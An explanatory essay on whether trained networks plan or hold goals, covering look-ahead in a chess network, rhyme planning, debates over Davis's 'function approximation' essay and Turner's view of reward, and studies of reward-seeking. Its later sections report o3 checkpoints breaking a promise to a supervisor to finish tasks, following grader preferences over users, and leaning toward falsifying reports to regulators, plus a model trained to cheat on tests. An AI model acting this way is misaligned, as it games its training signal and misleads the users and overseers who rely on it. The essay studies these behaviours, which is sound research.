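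The researchers changed a small detail of the board so that a different first move became best, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. In a middle layer, doing this for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential square with no special role in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

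One attention head (a unit that moves information between squares) is part of the route that this information takes. It often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. This connection is one of about 1.5 million in each run of the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it alone to zero lowered the right move's probability from, say, 50 percent to 18 percent or less.

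A network can look ahead along one line of play without searching among alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, therefore examined puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh seemed close to the network's limit.

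Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. 87 percent of them involved a sacrifice, and later layers shifted towards safer play. Changing a late layer's activations so that the opponent's threats influenced the network less allowed it to solve 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

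Sandmann and colleagues calculated that if these positions had appeared in training, the target would have put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the mistakes. A preference for safety that works in ordinary games seems to have carried over to positions where it does harm. Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

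### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write most of a line of verse before looking for a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme first. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept.)

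Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. It usually wrote a sensible line leading up to that word. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed planning in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

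Later work on openly available models shows why probes need to be backed by interventions. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in large models from three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept drawing on the word at the end of the first line. With probes alone, all three models would have seemed to use a plan stored at the line break. Another intervention study, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters kept relying on the last word of the first line, as Ma and Rui report.

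Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test, counting a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually chose the right article, while the smallest models in the family always chose "a". Removing features related to "accountant" made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening such features fivefold made "an" much more likely. But when writing couplets, even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead.

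### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Some abilities that look like a single general procedure rest on many narrow rules. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another gives 5 as the last digit when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together, they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not what they had seen inside it.

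Sandmann and colleagues cite similar work from 2025 by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic through collections of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. These findings support part of the deflationary argument, because they show that neither correct answers nor a model's own explanation proves that the network has learned the textbook procedure.

Narrow rules can still apply widely. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude had memorized the sums of single digits, much as people do, but it could use this lookup table as part of a more flexible calculation, even in texts that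 contained no addition sign.

### Fitting a line inside a transformer

In other cases, a network may carry out an optimization procedure without acting as an agent. Suppose a prompt gives examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each y is the same unknown multiple of x, and then asks for the y that goes with a new x. One way to answer is to fit a slope w by reducing the total squared error

½(wx₁ − y₁)² + ½(wx₂ − y₂)² + …

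Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …). The prediction is then

wx = ηy₁(x₁x) + ηy₂(x₂x) + …

An attention layer without softmax can compute exactly this sum. The new x serves as the query, each example's x_i as a key and ηy_i as its value. The layer multiplies each value by the dot product of query and key, x_i·x, and adds up the results. The layer's weights are the same for every prompt, but it fits a new slope to each prompt's examples.

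For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6, which is correct. If the prompt contains (1, 2) twice, the same step gives w = 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4. A second layer can improve on this if the first layer also replaces each y_i with the remaining error. The second step raises w to 1.28 and the prediction to 3.84, and further layers bring it closer to 6.

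*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, a 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, argued that transformers perform this kind of regression and so are mesa-optimizing the regression error. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, and only for attention without softmax, so it doesn't show that a given language model uses them. The one-step formula can also be described more simply as a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how well its example matches the new input. Taufeeque and colleagues also object that fitting a line isn't agentic behaviour. The procedure reduces an error, but it doesn't choose actions to bring about a result in the world.

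### Why region counts can't detect planning

Counting linear regions could not have replaced these experiments, because most of the networks studied contain curved operations and so have no finite set of linear regions.

Counting regions would not settle the question even for a pure ReLU network. The theorem of Brunck and colleagues implies that the ten-layer controller that improves its guess in each round has an exact equivalent with only two hidden layers. Both networks apply the same linear rules to the same inputs, so they have the same number of regions, but two layers are too few for ten successive rounds of improvement.

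A researcher can distinguish the two networks by changing the guess halfway through the ten-layer network. The remaining layers start from the new guess and move it back towards the best action. The two-layer network has no sequence of guesses to change.

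## The argument that a fitted function has no goals of its own

According to one argument, trained networks have no goals of their own because they are functions fitted to data, and fitted functions don't want anything. The argument applies to every network, so finding a planner inside one doesn't answer it. Zack Davis developed a more careful version in the 2024 essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, also known as "Deep Learning Is Function Approximation", and part of that version is right.

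### A fit contains no copy of its loss

Davis replaces the usual terms with literal descriptions, even in the paper's long title, to strip away their associations. In a textbook, for example, "training" means adjusting constants until a formula fits some examples, but the word suggests a wild animal that might turn on its owner. With ReLUs the formula is piecewise linear, and Davis points out that it remains so no matter how many pieces it has.

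The essay explains a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen in the same way. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for each situation, a column for each action, and the expected future score in each cell. In Pong, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the same situation almost never comes up twice and the table is useless. The researchers replaced the table with a network, which can give similar scores to similar situations. Davis thinks this account leaves a different impression from a headline about digital brains that teach themselves.

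The essay mainly argues against a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that training a network on a loss function, even an exact and simple one, doesn't create an explicit representation of that loss inside the network that it would continue to pursue in new environments. He considers this a fatal problem for many safety proposals. Davis accepts this but asks why anyone would want such a representation, or what it would mean.

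Suppose someone wants one number to summarize the data 0, 1 and 2. The mean minimizes the total squared error, and the median minimizes the total absolute error. Both are 1, so the number can't contain a copy of the measure that selected it. For the data 0, 0 and 3, the two measures give different answers, because the mean is 1 and the median is 0. The measure, or loss function, determines how the fit responds to the data, and Davis argues that the same holds for a regression line and for a network. The loss function also has no effect until someone supplies the data, because without data there is no error to compute.

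Davis traces the confusion to a theory about where the danger lies. People who expect training to produce an inner agent with a utility function (a numerical measure of what it wants) see training as an attempt to copy the loss into that function, and the attempt then seems to fail in a frightening way. If training produces no inner agent, there is no utility function to copy the loss into.

### Agents built on purpose

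Davis allows that a function approximator could implement an agent, but guesses that dangerous agents will come from people who build them deliberately, with networks as components. In the Go program AlphaGo, for example, one network estimates which moves are promising, another estimates who is winning, and a search program written by people uses both. Davis quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compares the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

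Deliberately built systems can still do harm. Davis imagines a powerful search guided by a network that predicts how much money each action will add to a bank account. If the search finds that fraud brings in money, the network will learn to rate fraud highly and steer the system towards more of it. The harm happens because the designers chose the wrong function to approximate, even though the network generalizes correctly and has no need of a hidden goal.

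People have since built many agents by running language models in loops with tools, much as the essay suggested they might. But nobody designed the search in the Sokoban network, so an agent's parts can acquire abilities like search without anyone designing them.

### Replies to the essay

One reader replied that the phrase "function approximator" leaves out how the function is computed. Some internal process must turn the input into the output, and it would be surprising if a strong player's process in a game such as chess involved no looking ahead. A training method that searches for accurate ways to compute the function may therefore find one that itself uses search. The later experiments on Leela Chess Zero's network supported the guess about chess. The comparison with cars also seems weaker, because people know what is inside a wheel because they designed it.

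Another reader defended the idea that a network can internalize its loss. Once the training data are filled in, the loss is a function of the network alone:

𝓛(f) = average over the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. If training finds the network with the lowest possible 𝓛, then that network is by definition the best policy for minimizing 𝓛 on those examples. Decision theorists often define a utility function by what an agent chooses, not by what is written inside it. By that standard, the network acts as though it wants a low loss, and so does a regression line.

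This is correct, but it establishes little about goals. The number 1 is optimal for the data 0, 1 and 2 under both squared and absolute error, so being optimal doesn't identify a single objective. It also doesn't determine what happens on new inputs, since going to the coin and going to the exit were both perfect on the training levels. The reader who raised the point under Davis's essay similarly concluded that a network with the lowest possible loss might be searching for something else internally, and that even one that pursued the training loss might not do what people want on new inputs.

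A third objection was that the function-approximation view doesn't predict which functions a network will learn. The commenter compared sparse parity with protein folding. In sparse parity, the answer is 1 if an odd number of a few secret positions in a string of bits contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the positions are 1, 3 and 9, for instance, the string 101000001 has a 1 in all three, so the answer is 1. A very small circuit can compute this, but networks must be enormous to learn it from slightly noisy examples. Yet networks learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem that had defeated scientists for decades. If no accepted definition of simplicity explains both results, the view gives no grounds for declaring in advance that power-seeking is too complicated for training to find. Someone replied that parity may be harder than it sounds, because a single wrong bit reverses the answer,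 and that protein folding may be easier, because evolution managed it.

The bluntest reply came from the writer Gwern, who argued that the word "just" proves too much. A tiger is just a set of atoms, and a program is just a list of bits. With a suitable encoding, an artificial general intelligence is just a position in the digits of pi, and whole numbers are harmless. Gwern also rejected the comparison with a line, since language models appear to carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. (The attention layers that fit a new slope to each prompt show that suitable weights for this exist.)

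Another commenter suggested replacing "neural network" with Davis's long phrase in existing arguments that AI will become goal-directed. The substitution makes the arguments sound odder but doesn't change their strength. Davis told Gwern that the essay was meant for people who speculate about the future of AI without having read the textbooks, whose authors don't think they are writing about agents. That is a reasonable purpose, but how textbook authors see their subject doesn't limit what a network can compute.

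### The redescription fallacy

Gwern's complaint resembles one by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they describe a "redescription fallacy": concluding that a system lacks some cognitive capacity merely because its operations can also be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms. Applied to goals, the reasoning would be:

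1. A trained ReLU network is a piecewise linear function fitted to data.
2. No piecewise linear function fitted to data has goals.
3. Therefore, a trained ReLU network has no goals.

The first premise is true, and the conclusion follows from the two together, but the mathematics of linear regions doesn't support the second premise. Karg and Lucia's small controllers are piecewise linear functions fitted to data, and they steer a system to its target almost optimally from thousands of starting points. One can reasonably deny that these controllers have goals, perhaps because a goal requires internal search or an explicit objective. But then showing that a different network has no goals requires examining it for search or an objective, and counting its linear pieces doesn't test for either.

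Low-level descriptions sometimes rule out high-level abilities. For example, a ReLU network that runs once has only finitely many linear pieces, so it cannot tell odd from even for every whole number. This argument has the same form as the one about goals, but here a proof supports the premise that links the low-level description to the missing ability.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a particular network implements an agent just because functions can. Describing the network as minimizing something isn't enough to show that it has a goal, because the theorem of Hempel and colleagues allows this description even for a straight line. The supposed goal also has to predict new behaviour, as the preference scores did in Brown and Young's mazes.

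Davis is therefore right that fitting a function to data doesn't automatically put a copy of the loss inside it, but it doesn't follow that the function has no goals. It could have goals unrelated to the loss, and it could even come to pursue high scores if training happened to strengthen that habit.

### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner reached a similar view of reinforcement learning in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, without appealing to piecewise linearity. Turner's argument rests on how reward enters the calculation. In one of the simplest methods, after an agent takes an action and receives reward R, training changes the weights by

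η · R · (gradient of the log-probability of that action),

where η is a small constant and the gradient is the direction in which the action becomes more likely. If R doubles, the same change is twice as large. The reward acts as a multiplier on the change, and the network typically never receives it as an input.

On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation within an AI that influences its actions, and repeats an example from Turner. An agent rewarded for collecting trash might acquire the pattern "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it." This pattern refers to trash, not reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue but isn't what the statue depicts.

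A reader of Davis's essay illustrated Turner's view with a drug that would give an agent a very high reward, but that the agent never takes during training. The formula never strengthens the action of taking it, so there is no particular reason to expect the agent to want the drug later, even if it realizes how much reward the drug would bring. The reader who had defended the idea of an internalized loss thought Turner's objection was overstated. Training turns rewards into a loss, so the point about optimal policies applies here too.

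Turner is right that reward doesn't become a goal just because training uses it. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value mainly their reward, but the first claim alone doesn't guarantee this. A language model can know that programs grade its answers. If it sometimes works out what the grader checks for and acts accordingly, high rewards will strengthen that pattern like any other.

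### Versions of o3 that followed the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether this happens in practice. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

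The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style, and a second copy on documents with the styles swapped. Each copy read about 20 million tokens. The documents described only which style the grader rewards and which style users prefer, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

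Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style f:

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't).

A model that always obeyed the grader would score 100 percentage points, one that always obeyed users would score −100, and one that ignored both would score about 0. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

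Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average shift towards the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones. The shift changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the models more sensitive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

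Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking them when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent overall. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap in the early version and a large one in the late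 version.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change for a second cheating model, which Redwood had already judged to have taken up cheating less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

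These results mainly cover coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. Because the versions of o3 had no safety training, the figures don't show how released models behave.

Still, the late version did more than repeat actions that had earned reward. Its behaviour changed with documents about a grader's preferences, even arbitrary ones about coding style. Neither a copy of the loss formula nor a fixed habit such as "always finish the task" would produce this. The evidence fits a model that represents its grader's preferences and uses that representation to choose its actions. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that model's representation of the grader, its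 behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

### Which habits spread in training

The early and late versions of o3 are both "just" fitted functions, so that description can't explain why one follows the grader more than the other. Several recent studies try to explain such changes by treating training as selection among habits, using mathematics from population genetics.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) begins from the way a common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. An answer becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage, meaning how far its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a habit appears in a fraction π of the answers, and answers with it score g higher than answers without it. The group's average is then πg above the score of the other answers, so the habit's advantage is g − πg = (1 − π)g. In the report's formula, the boost to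 the habit is proportional to both π and its advantage, which makes it proportional to

g · π(1 − π).

A habit found in 1 percent of answers therefore gets about one twenty-fifth of the boost that an equally rewarding habit found in half of them gets. A habit that never appears gets no boost, like the drug that the agent never tried. The report found that a habit's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterward, but that reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. Including how much reward the habit earned improved the predictions.

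Training can also make a habit more common even if the habit does nothing to increase reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give each of four answers. Two are correct and mention the grader, one is wrong and mentions the grader, and one is wrong and doesn't. If training raises the probability of each correct answer from 25 to 27.5 percent and lowers that of each wrong answer to 22.5 percent, the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 75 to 77.5 percent, even though mentioning the grader didn't help make any answer correct.

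*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined this effect in a language model being trained on school mathematics problems. It used the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait as it is passed on. The paper tracked three internal features that were initially linked to high reward, to low reward, or to neither. Each feature's initial link to reward matched the direction in which selection changed it, but the size and course of the change could differ.

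Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if 1,000 training updates are spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced about 10 times, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced by all 1,000 updates. In the post's toy mathematical model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

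This would complicate the remedy of varying the tasks, which often worked for agents in games. Agents that ran to the exit lost reward when the coin was elsewhere, but a competent reward-seeker loses no reward on more varied tasks as long as it can still tell what the grader will reward.

Even clear evidence that a model follows its grader would leave its motive uncertain. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that training doesn't change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously, because they carry different risks.
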